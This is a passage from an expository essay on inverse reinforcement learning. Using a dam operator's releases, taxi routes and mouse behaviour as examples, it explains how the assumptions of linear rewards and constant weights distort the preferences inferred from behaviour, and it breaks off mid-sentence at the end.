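# Linear rewards and constant weights: what they distort when preferences are inferred from behaviour

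## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and the two assumptions usually made

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for using a decision-maker's behaviour to infer what it wants. The decision-maker may be a person, an animal or an organisation. IRL produces a reward function, which gives each combination of situation and action a number for how much the decision-maker values it at that moment. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes the reward function and a program learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

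Economists have long studied a similar problem under the names revealed preference and dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the economic and machine-learning traditions began independently and converged on similar mathematics. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that most work on eliciting preferences concerns single choices. IRL, by contrast, deals with sequences of choices.

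Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so an analyst has to restrict the form of the reward before estimating it from data. Methods usually assume that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of features (measured quantities that the analyst picks in advance), and that the weights are constant across all time steps and periods of the data. Real preferences may violate either assumption. Farmers may easily cope with a small water shortage but be ruined by one twice the size, and a dam operator may fear floods more after experiencing one.

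### The dam operator's problem

Suppose the decision-maker operates a dam on a lake, a case researchers have also studied with real records from Lake Como in Italy. Each morning the operator observes the state s, which includes the lake level and the season, and chooses an action a, the amount of water to release. The next state also depends on the day's inflow, which nobody knows in advance, so the action determines only how likely each possible next state is. Holding back too much water can let a storm flood the towns on the shore, while releasing too much in spring can leave the farms downstream short in August. This structure is a Markov decision process, and the operator's rule for choosing an action in each state, which may be partly random, is a policy, written π.

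The reward R(s,a) scores a single day. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards expected from following it over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t days ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a flood a hundred days away counts a little over a third as much as a flood today.

The forward problem is to find the best policy for a known reward. The inverse problem, in AIhub's formal statement, is to infer R from a policy that the decision-maker has computed from R. The analyst therefore needs a model of how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest is that the operator always takes the best action, but a single lapse refutes it. The usual replacement is the Boltzmann choice model, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

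P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and carrying on afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 1 and one release is better than another by one unit of Q, the operator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from an economist's premise that the decision-maker always chooses the best action, and that the choices look random to the analyst only because they depend partly on things the analyst cannot see.

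### Linear rewards and feature expectations

For the dam, let φ₁ be the height of the lake above the flood threshold on a given day and φ₂ the shortfall in the water delivered to farms. A linear reward with constant weights is then

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a),

with both weights negative, since flooding and shortage are both bad. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this form simplifies. The value of a policy becomes

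V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The vector μ(π) contains the feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two numbers, one for flooding and one for shortage, are therefore enough to value years of operation under that policy. Moving w outside the expectation relies on both assumptions. Linearity separates the weights from the states, and constancy allows the same w to be factored out of the sum over time. If the weights drifted, each day's features would need their own weights, and the totals would no longer determine the policy's value.

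In a made-up example, an operator chooses between two policies. Keeping the lake low leads to expected totals of 2 units of flooding and 10 of shortage, while keeping it high leads to 6 and 4. If the operator gives each unit of flooding a weight of x and each unit of shortage a weight of y, the weighted totals are 2x + 10y for the low lake and 6x + 4y for the high lake. An operator who picks the policy with the smaller total and keeps the lake low must have x greater than 1.5y. The choice therefore gives only a lower bound on the ratio x/y.

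### Fitting the weights

Richer data narrow the range, but matching an operator's feature expectations still leaves a choice, because many policies produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with the principle of maximum entropy. Among all probability distributions over paths that match the observed totals, they took the one that shows no further preference between paths. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution makes a path's probability proportional to exp(w·f), where f holds the total of each feature along the path. The weights that make the observed paths most probable can then be found by climbing the gradient of the log-likelihood:

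∇L(w) = observed feature counts − feature counts predicted under w.

Suppose the records show 3 units of flooding and 8 of shortage a year, while the trial weights predict 4 and 7. The gradient is (−1, +1). The model predicts too much flooding and too little shortage, so the flood weight should become more negative and the shortage weight should move towards zero. The adjustment stops when the predicted and recorded values match for every feature.

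Ziebart and colleagues compared this model of whole paths with a Boltzmann model of single actions, in which Q is calculated as if all later choices were perfect. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, because it divides the probability equally at each junction. The difference disappears if Q also allows for noise in later choices. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that maximum-entropy IRL and economists' dynamic models then share the same recursion.

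Inflow to a lake is random, and for random outcomes the 2008 formula is only an approximation. Its successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that matching features and maximising the likelihood of the observed actions are equivalent given unlimited data, and on any data set if outcomes are certain. With random outcomes and finite data, they are no longer equivalent. Feature matching is still a convex problem, which means any local optimum is also the best overall solution, but maximising the likelihood is in general not convex.

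### Why researchers adopted the assumptions

Computation came first. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and reduced it to a linear programme, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly and exactly. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the argument for a reward that depends on the state alone. A policy is optimal if, for every alternative action a,

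(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

R is the list of rewards, one per state; P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed actions and Pₐ those under the alternative. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the observed policy, so the condition is that no alternative leads to better states on average. These inequalities are linear in R and stay linear when R is a weighted sum of features, which is how Ng and Russell handled state spaces too large to tabulate. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they chose one that gives the observed actions a much higher value than the next-best actions, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. Zhu and colleagues still recommend the method for psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments build on the inferred reward and are undermined if the fit cannot be reproduced.

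Linearity also saves economists computation. Rawat and Rust explain that an analyst with K known features and a preliminary estimate of the policy can solve K + 1 systems of equations once at the start, instead of solving the whole decision problem again for every trial set of weights.

Linear rewards also need little data. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, two minutes of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles. The weights were also easy to interpret. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a driver who avoided other cars and +0.234 for one who tried to hit them. Abbeel and Ng wrote that such values "generally make intuitive sense", but warned that their theory guaranteed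 nothing about the weights.

The main argument for constant weights is that they allow data from different people and situations to be pooled. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, at all times of day, over more than 100,000 miles. They assumed that the weights did not depend on the destination and fitted one set to all drivers and hours, so every trip in the training data added evidence about the same 22 road features. In the fitted model, each additional road segment was as undesirable to a driver as 1.4 extra seconds of driving. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance actually driven, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route.

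These are arguments from convenience, and they would be just as good if the drivers' preferences were neither linear nor constant. The taxi result shows that a simple reward can predict well, but the comparison did not include a nonlinear or changing one. Abbeel and Ng defended linearity on theoretical grounds, arguing that it restricts the reward little if the features are rich enough, and not at all if there is a separate feature for every state and action. That is correct, but an analyst who relies on this defence gives up the small number of parameters and the readable weights. Adding features also doesn't justify the assumption of constant weights, since even a complete table of rewards can be wrong about a decision-maker whose tastes change.

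Both assumptions remain in use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a linear reward with a single weight vector for the whole time horizon, and prove that the squared error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. They leave more general rewards to future work. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study very large populations of interacting decision-makers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. They consider both a linear reward, which yields a convex problem, and a far more flexible one, which needed a separate analysis. Neither reward changes over time.

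### Why behaviour never singles out one reward

If every weight is zero, every policy is optimal. In a problem without an end, adding the same constant to every reward does not change any decision. Doubling the penalties for both flooding and shortage also leaves decisions unchanged, as long as the operator always takes the best action. Under the Boltzmann model, the size of the weights does affect behaviour, but only relative to the noise level σ, so large weights with a lot of noise can produce the same behaviour as small weights with little noise.

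Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. Let h(s) be any function of the state, such as the amount of water in the lake, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to each day's reward, where s′ is the next state. The best policy stays the same, even though the new reward seems to express a different taste, since it rewards the operator for filling the lake and penalises emptying it. When the discounted terms are summed along a path, each day's h(s′) cancels the next day's −h(s), leaving only −h(s₀), which is fixed before the operator does anything. Records from this dam, however many there are, therefore can't show whether the operator likes a full lake for its own sake.

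Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and this problem is worst when the reward is fully flexible. Rawat and Rust note that setting R(s,a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the observed choice probability, fits any behaviour perfectly (taking σ as 1), while the true reward may be quite different. Assuming a linear reward removes much of this freedom. If flooding and shortage are the only features, a reward for stored water is in general not a weighted sum of them, so the analyst never considers it. The assumption excludes that reward, not the data, so the inferred weights are only as trustworthy as the choice of features.

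### Imitation, prediction and valuation

How much a wrong assumption matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. An automatic controller that replaces the operator on the same lake only needs to imitate the operator. Abbeel and Ng argue that if a policy's feature expectations are within ε of the operator's, its value is too, whatever the true weights are, provided they are scaled to a total size of at most 1. The controller can therefore be good even if the recovered weights are badly wrong. If the true reward is not quite linear, the extra loss is at most of the order of the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

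A reward that fits past behaviour may not correctly predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. With little past variation to learn from, economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how buyers would behave under other rates. In such work, rewards that fit the old data equally well can give different predictions. When the shaped reward for the dam is written as a function of state and action, it incorporates the old inflow probabilities. If a new reservoir upstream alters the inflow, the added terms no longer cancel, and two rewards that matched every past release predict different future releases.

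A regulator may instead want to know how much flooding the operator would accept to spare the farms a given shortage. The answer is the ratio of the weights, and a model that predicts every release can still get that ratio wrong. In their review of travel choice, Tran and colleagues write that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences", and they set different tests for the two claims. Trips held out of the fitting can test prediction for the population and network they came from. Testing whether preferences have been recovered requires an intervention, or data that the researchers generated from known weights.

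## What a linear reward says about a decision-maker

Under a linear reward, an operator would accept the same amount of water shortage to avoid each extra unit of flooding every day, however high the lake is and however dry the fields already are. A regulator who uses the fitted weights to infer how the operator trades flooding against shortage is relying on this assumption. How far the assumption departs from a real operator's preferences depends on which features the analyst includes in the reward.

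### The restriction lies in the features

Any reward function is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, because that feature's weight can equal the reward for the pair. Calling someone's reward linear without specifying the features therefore rules nothing out.

Coarser features do limit which rewards a linear function can represent. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, which they divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. The 64 weights can represent any pattern of rewards across regions, but no differences among the 256 cells within a region. The true reward had no such differences because Abbeel and Ng built it from the same 64 features, but an analyst with real records has no guarantee that the chosen features can represent the true reward.

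The standard defence of linear rewards goes back to Ng and Russell (2000). *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) restates it: linear rewards are generally sufficient because the features can represent any non-linearity. Suppose the harm from a water shortage d grows with its square, so that doubling the shortage quadruples the harm. The reward is then non-linear in d but linear in the feature d². An analyst who does not know the curve can supply several features, such as d itself and the amounts by which d exceeds 10, 20 and 30. The weight on d sets the initial slope, and each of the other weights sets how much the slope changes at one of those points. With enough points, the sum can closely follow any continuous curve. Fitting is no harder than before, because the reward is still linear in the weights.

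This works for an analyst who already knows which quantities matter and how they combine. *Basis for Intentions* (2022), a paper on learning features from many tasks, notes that early IRL relied on hand-made features that researchers knew to be relevant to the reward. In Shi and Knox's procedure, two of the three steps come before anyone fits a weight. The designer first lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. The designer then finds a measurable stand-in for each and uses a map of causes and effects to drop the redundant ones. For a self-driving car, "drive safely" becomes "minimize collisions", which Shi and Knox measure by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). They assume that the designer can determine the causal map and that adequate stand-ins exist. An analyst who has only records of behaviour must discover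 the objectives from those records, without being able to ask people what they want as a designer can.

An analyst can seldom supply every feature that might matter. Five measurements with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations, while a century of daily releases provides only about 36,500 decisions. Treating each measurement separately takes only 50 features but assumes that the measurements do not interact. Leaving out a relevant feature can also bias the weights on the others.

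### What fixed features exclude

Suppose the two features, flooding and shortage, have weights of −2 and −1. The operator will accept up to two units of shortage to prevent one unit of flooding. This rate of exchange is the same whether the farms have plenty of water or would be ruined by one more dry week.

Constant weights also cannot represent interactions between features. If a flood has just destroyed the crop, a shortage the following week does little further harm, yet the linear reward counts both in full. Nor can the weights represent thresholds or saturation. Once a farm has lost its harvest, more shortage cannot harm that harvest further, but each additional unit still lowers the reward by as much as the first. The flood feature is a partial exception. The analyst added one bend to the reward by hand, defining the feature as the lake's height above the flood threshold, so that it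 stays at zero until the lake reaches that level. Further bends, such as one at the height where water enters the hospital, need their own features.

Strict priorities are harder to rule out in practice. An operator might refuse any extra flooding, however slight, for any saving in shortage. No finite ratio of weights represents this preference exactly, but if flooding comes in whole units and shortage never exceeds 500, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 leads to the same choices whenever the outcomes are known in advance. The choices can differ when outcomes are uncertain. At that ratio, a 0.001-unit rise in expected flooding counts the same as one unit of shortage, so the fitted model predicts that the operator would accept the rise to save the farms two units of shortage, when the real operator would refuse.

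### When an additive form is correct

Utility theory, the study of when numbers can represent preferences, offers exact conditions for a form slightly more general than a linear one:

U(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Each uᵢ may be curved, but the reward is still linear if the analyst uses these curves as features. The conditions therefore determine whether transforming each measurement separately is enough, or whether the analyst also needs features that combine several measurements.

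For choices between outcomes that are certain, the condition is preferential independence. A group of measurements is preferentially independent of the rest if someone's preferences among its levels stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other measurements. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reissued in 2013), Gerard Debreu studied people who can rank all outcomes consistently and whose clear preferences survive very small changes in the outcomes. If at least three measurements matter to such a person and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive utility represents the ranking. With only two measurements, it isn't enough for each to be independent of the other, and the additive form requires a further condition.

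A crop that needs water in both April and July breaks preferential independence. The operator prefers an April delivery to generating more electricity if the farms will also get water in July, but prefers the electricity if they won't, because the crop will then fail anyway. An additive utility can't represent both preferences, whatever curves it uses, because the gains it assigns to April water and to electricity don't depend on what happens in July. An IRL model adds up rewards across days, so it has the same problem even if each day's features are perfect, unless the state in July includes a record of what the farms received in April.

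Choices under risk call for a stronger condition, which Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined through gambles. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later called it additive independence. Suppose a year can turn out well or badly for flooding, and well or badly for supply. One gamble is a coin toss between a year in which both go well and a year in which both go badly. In the other gamble exactly one of them goes well, and the coin decides which. Both gambles give flooding an even chance of going well, and supply too. An additive utility assigns them the same value,

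½[u₁(good) + u₁(bad) + u₂(good) + u₂(bad)],

so the decision-maker must be indifferent between them. Fishburn proved the converse: if someone is indifferent within all such pairs of gambles, their utility is additive. A regional government that can pay for one disaster a year but would be bankrupted by two is far from indifferent. It prefers the gamble with exactly one disaster. Fishburn remarked that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria depend on independence for their validity, often without anyone saying so. The same is true of a linear reward.

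Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, defined a weaker condition called utility independence, under which a person's attitude to gambles on one measurement does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. When this holds in both directions for two measurements, the utility can be written as

U = u₁ + u₂ + k·u₁u₂,

with suitably scaled curves. Setting each u to 1 in a good year and 0 in a bad one, the gamble on both or neither is worth 1 + k/2, and the gamble on exactly one is worth 1. The regional government therefore has a negative k. Its preferences become linear once the analyst adds the product as a third feature, but someone has to think of adding it.

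### Linear rewards, weighted totals and memory

People often confuse three separate assumptions: that the reward is linear in the features, that a decision-maker judges a policy by a weighted sum of its totals on several objectives, and that the reward depends only on the present state and action. Suppose farms are short by 1 unit of water a day for 100 days in one summer, and by 10 units a day for 10 days in another. Without discounting, a reward linear in daily shortage gives both summers the same score, because each has a total shortage of 100 units. If harm is instead the square of each day's shortage, it totals 100 in the long mild drought and 1,000 in the short severe one. This second reward is not linear in the shortage, but it still depends only on the present day, and the summer's score is still the sum of its daily rewards.

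Suppose the operator has promised to keep the whole summer's shortage to at most 80 units. The shortage exceeds that limit in both summers. A reward that depends only on today's shortage cannot represent the promise, because one more unit breaks it if the total so far is 80 but not if the total is 20.

Suppose someone ranks policies by their expected totals on several objectives, using any rule they like. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if some reward on the present state and action reproduces the entire ranking, then a weighted sum of the objectives does too. Apart from degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot represent strict priority for one objective, concern for whichever objective does worst, or a wish to maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold. Skalse and Abate also show that no such reward can rank all policies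 in a way that reflects aversion to risk in the total, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5.

These results concern the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones. Skalse and Abate note that some reward always makes a given policy the best, provided the policy always picks the same action in a given state, regardless of the past. An analyst can therefore find a reward that fits a flawless operator's behaviour perfectly but ranks the rejected alternatives in the wrong order. A regulator needs that order to compare new proposals, though it may not matter for a controller that only imitates the operator.

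When someone cares most about whichever objective is doing worst, their best choice depends on the totals so far. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which someone cares about the smaller of two totals and must choose between adding (4,4) and adding (0,5). If the totals so far are (3,3), adding (4,4) is better, because it gives (7,7) rather than (3,8). If they are (5,0), adding (0,5) is better, because it gives (5,5) rather than (9,4). An observer who sees only the present choice would see the same person choose differently in what looks like the same situation.

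Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well standard methods work when the reward depends on what the agent has already done. Their simulated agent moved around a small office with labelled locations. Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum-entropy IRL both learned to reach a single location while avoiding obstacles. Both failed on four tasks in which order mattered: bringing coffee to the office, bringing the mail, bringing both, and patrolling four points in sequence. A single weight on being in the office is the same whether or not the agent has coffee. Their own method first learned a small memory from the demonstrations, with separate states such as "has coffee" and "has no coffee". It then fitted separate weights in each state, and it learned all four tasks.

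The successful reward was still linear in the features within each memory state, so the failures came from the missing memory rather than from linearity. Adding memory also works for the operator's promise. If the state includes the summer's total shortage so far, a reward on the present state can penalise crossing 80. As with curved features, the analyst has to know what to include. Saqur and colleagues gave their method a list of the locations that mattered.

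### A compromise that no weights select

A weighted sum can fail to represent a preference for balance, even when memory plays no part. Suppose the operator chooses one of three plans each year, each scored on flood protection and supply, where higher is better. Keeping the lake low scores (10,0), keeping it high scores (0,10), and a middle plan scores (4,4). The operator always picks the middle plan.

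Let a be the weight on flood protection and b the weight on supply, with neither negative. The low lake is then worth 10a, the high lake 10b, and the middle plan 4a + 4b. The low and high lakes are worth 5a + 5b on average. If either weight is positive, this is more than 4a + 4b, so at least one of them beats the middle plan.

| Plan | Scores | Value with a = 1, b = 1 | Value with a = 2, b = 1 | Smaller score | Sum of square roots |
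|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lake | (10,0) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Middle | (4,4) | 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| High lake | (0,10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The operator's choice is sensible. Neither alternative is better on both counts, and anyone who cares about the worse of the two scores, or who values each extra point less than the last, will agree with it. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position, who prefers a site with modest amounts of two minerals to richer sites with only one, perhaps to satisfy clients with different interests. In their terms, the middle plan is on the Pareto front, the set of plans that no other plan beats on one objective without losing on another. But it is not on the convex hull, the smaller set of plans that are best for some choice of weights.

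An analyst who assumes a linear reward will fit one regardless. Under the Boltzmann model with σ = 1, the probability of the middle plan is

P = 1 / [1 + exp(6a − 4b) + exp(6b − 4a)].

The two exponentials multiply to exp(2a + 2b), so their sum is at least 2exp(a + b). With non-negative weights, the sum is smallest when both weights are zero, which gives P its maximum value of 1/3. The fitted model therefore represents a completely consistent operator as someone who cares about neither good and picks at random. Many multi-objective methods require positive weights that add up to 1. The best such weights are ½ and ½, which give the observed choice a probability of 16%, compared with 1/3 for a random guess.

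Allowing negative weights improves the fit but makes the interpretation worse. At zero weights the model predicts an average of 4.67 points of each good, but the recorded average is 4, so fitting pushes both weights below zero. Weights of −1 and −1 give the middle plan a probability of 79%, and weights of −2 and −2 give it 96%. The likelihood keeps rising as the weights fall, so they converge only if the analyst limits or penalises their size. The fitted weights imply that the operator dislikes both flood protection and water for farms, and picks the middle plan because it has the least of the two combined. The model with weights of −2 therefore predicts that the operator would almost certainly choose a fourth plan that scored (0,0), with no protection and no water.

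Equal positive weights would have explained the choice if the analyst had supplied the square roots of the two scores as features. This is Ng and Russell's defence, and it depends on the analyst suspecting diminishing returns beforehand and taking the square root of the right quantity. If protection and supply build up day by day, the square root of the year's total is not the sum of the daily square roots, so the state has to include the running totals.

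A model can keep the objectives separate and still have this problem. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) infers a vector of rewards from people's comparisons because a single number can hide trade-offs, but it still assumes that one weight vector governs each person's preferences. No vector of non-negative weights can account for an operator who prefers the middle plan to both extremes.

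### Averages and single outcomes

A defender of the weighted sum could reply that the operator can toss a coin each year and follow one of the extreme plans from start to finish. Abbeel and Ng mix policies in this way and point out that the feature expectations mix in the same proportion. The coin toss therefore yields (5,5) on average, which beats the middle plan's (4,4) on both counts. Roijers and colleagues show more generally that a person who cares only about averages, prefers more of each good and is willing to randomise needs only the plans that are best for some weights, and mixtures of them. Even so, the weights cannot explain why someone would want an even balance. With weights of 1 and 1, the low lake, the high lake and every mixture of the two are all worth 10.

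Someone who has to live with each year's result will value the coin toss differently. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguish the utility of the average outcome, u(E[x]), from the average utility of the outcomes, E[u(x)]. Let u be the smaller of the two scores. The coin toss has an average outcome of (5,5), whose utility of 5 beats the middle plan's 4. But each actual outcome is (10,0) or (0,10), both with a utility of 0, so the average utility is 0. The square-root utility also reverses the order, since the coin toss is worth 4.47 by the first calculation and 3.16 by the second, against 4 for the middle plan. The two calculations always agree for a linear utility, so an analyst who assumes linearity cannot represent the difference.

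Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival makes up for a late one, so only the average counts. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. They say some decisions about dams belong with the second case, because no one should consider a random policy that might open the gates and flood a town, however good its other outcomes are. Roijers and colleagues have similar doubts about choosing a patient's treatment by tossing a coin.

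The distinction also affects imitation. Suppose an operator finds a plan that scores (5,5) every year. Abbeel and Ng's method may return a mixture of policies, and a coin toss between the two extreme plans would match this operator's feature expectations exactly. Their guarantee would hold, since the coin toss and the operator's plan are equally good under any linear reward. But the controller would leave the town without flood protection in half the years and the farms without water in the other half.

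Behaviour over several years can help to tell the two kinds of operator apart. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which alternating between two extreme actions, with no randomness, beats a steady compromise on both objectives. For the three plans here, alternating between a low and a high lake beats the middle plan, (4,4), on both objectives whenever next year's results count for more than two thirds as much as this year's. An operator who cared only about long-run totals could then do better by alternating, so if an operator is free to alternate and still chooses the middle plan every year, that is evidence of concern for how each year turns out.

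## What constant weights say about a decision-maker

If an operator with constant weights would accept two units of shortage to avoid one unit of flooding in May 1980, they would accept the same trade in August 1980 and in May 2010. Their releases can still vary a great deal, because the expected effects of a release depend on the lake level, the season and the forecast. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have changed.

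### Constant over which period?

Analysts usually divide their data into episodes, such as taxi trips, runs through a maze or years of operating a dam. Let wᵢₜ be the weights at step t of episode i. Analysts usually assume that wᵢₜ is the same for every i and t, but weights can be constant on one timescale and vary on another. A dam operator who cares more about shortage in July than in May, in the same way every year, has weights that vary within each episode but not between episodes. An operator who fears floods more after a bad year, and keeps the new weights throughout the next year, has weights that vary only between episodes. Weights may also drift so slowly that they barely change from one year to the next but differ clearly between the first and last decades.

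The length of the records affects which of these failures matters. Ziebart and colleagues followed taxi drivers for 12 weeks, so the drivers' priorities had little time to drift slowly, although they could still change during a trip. A century of dam records is long enough for every kind of change to occur.

### Adding time or history to the state

Any reward that changes over time becomes constant if the analyst adds the time to the state. Suppose the reward on day t is w(t)·φ(s,a). Define a larger state (s,t), which includes the date, and a new reward

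R̃((s,t),a) = w(t)·φ(s,a).

R̃ takes the date as an input, so it is a single fixed function. It is also linear with constant weights if each feature has a separate copy for each date, equal to the original on that date and zero on all others. With two features and 365 dates, R̃ has 730 constant weights. Saying that the weights are constant therefore rules nothing out until the analyst specifies the state and the features.

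The larger state needs more data. Fifty years of records contain only fifty decisions for each day of the year. If t is instead a calendar date, which never recurs, the analyst must estimate two weights from one decision, and the fit gives no information about tomorrow.

Adding variables to the state also requires more computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one step of policy iteration, a standard way to solve a decision problem, grows with the cube of the number of states. A memory variable with ten levels multiplies the number of states by ten and the number of operations by a thousand, unless the problem has some structure that allows a shortcut. Adding the date allows one because time only runs forwards, so the analyst can solve the last day first and work back.

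The number of possible states grows faster when the state includes past locations than when it includes the date. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives the example of a mouse in a maze with 127 locations. A state that holds the last two locations has 127² = 16,129 possible values, and one that holds the last three has more than two million.

A good summary of the history can be much smaller than the full history. In one of Sheng and colleagues' simulations, an agent on a grid of 25 squares heads for a goal but sometimes runs into a barrier. Each time it does, a hidden frustration counter c goes up by one, and the agent abandons the goal with probability 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9. The probability stops rising at c = 6, so the counter needs only seven values. Combined with two possible aims and 25 squares, these give 350 states, and the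 reward is a fixed function of the state. An analyst who records only the square sees an agent whose goals change for no visible reason. Sheng and colleagues' method is designed to learn such a summary from the data, so the analyst does not need to know it in advance.

### Six reasons why behaviour changes

Suppose an operator kept the lake lower in spring after 1990 than before. The weights may have drifted. If the region slowly came to depend more on lakeside tourism than on farming, the flood weight could have grown a little each year. To test this, an analyst can compare releases on days with the same lake level, season, forecast and rules in 1970, 1990 and 2010. If the weights drifted, the releases should move steadily in one direction, without a jump after any particular event.

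Weights can also respond to events. If floods make the operator more afraid of flooding, releases on matched days should shift after each flood, and perhaps shift back after several quiet years. Hunger, thirst and fatigue can similarly change an animal's weights. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses two groups of ten mice that explored the 127-location maze in the dark for seven hours. The mice in the one group that was short of water first looked for the water port, then gradually returned to the entrance as they drank enough. This fits a weight on water that falls as thirst does, but the two groups contained different animals. A stricter test would give the same mouse water before some runs and not before others.

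A change in constraints or dynamics can look like a change in weights. According to Sheng and colleagues, the port in this maze supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that leaves after a drink may have had enough, or it may be just as thirsty but have learned that the port is now dry. A port that refilled at once would distinguish the two explanations, because a mouse that was still thirsty would stay. At the dam, a new legal limit on the spring lake level could explain the change in releases. The analyst can add the limit to the model and check whether the weights fitted before 1990 predict the releases after that year.

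Beliefs are harder to separate from weights. The expected harm from a flood is its probability times its weight, so a probability of 2% and a weight of 50 give an expected harm of 1. Raising the probability to 4% or the weight to 100 doubles the expected harm, so the operator would lower the lake by the same amount in either case. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone cannot identify rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknowns, but its policy has only 20 independent numbers.

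Analysts usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the decision-maker's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the operator comes to overestimate the risk of floods, an analyst who makes this assumption will infer a larger flood weight. The analyst could test whether beliefs explain the larger weight by asking the operator for flood forecasts before and after the change, or by observing a choice whose outcomes are certain. When rewards are known, an analyst can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0.

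The operator may also have become less careful. Suppose the weights are −2 for flooding and −1 for shortage. If the noise level σ doubles from 1 to 2 and the analyst keeps it fixed at 1, the estimates become −1 and −0.5. Their ratio is unchanged, so a change in the ratio needs another explanation. A choice in which one release is better on every count is a useful test, because a less careful operator will make more mistakes even there. Still, no choice data can distinguish more noise from caring half as much about everything.

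Finally, a different person may have taken over in 1990. Each operator could have constant weights even though the office's weights appear to change. Staff rosters can test this explanation. If it is right, the change should coincide with the handover, and the old pattern should return whenever the former operator covers a holiday.

These explanations can all apply at once. A single flood can frighten the operator, raise the official estimate of flood risk, and lead to both a new legal limit and the operator's dismissal. An analyst who has only the release records will struggle to separate the explanations, and needs the forecasts, rules and rosters from the same years.

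### Foreseen and unforeseen change

When weights change, behaviour depends on whether the decision-maker foresaw the change. Suppose the operator has one spare unit of water in May. Running it through the turbines produces electricity worth 1. Storing it lets the operator relieve a one-unit shortage on the farms in July. The farms are short of water in May too, but the shortage doesn't harm the young crop, so the operator's weight on relieving shortage is 0 in May and 3 in July. Ignoring discounting, storing the water is worth 3, so an operator who foresees the change stores it instead of generating electricity.

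An analyst who assumes constant weights will conclude that relieving a unit of shortage is worth more than 1 in every month, including May. The fitted model then predicts that the operator would give up a unit of electricity in May to send water to the farms immediately, which the real operator would refuse to do. The model fits the storage decision, but it leads the analyst to attribute that decision to concern about supply in May instead of a plan for July.

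The planning equations differ in one subscript. If the operator foresees future weights, the value of an action at time t is

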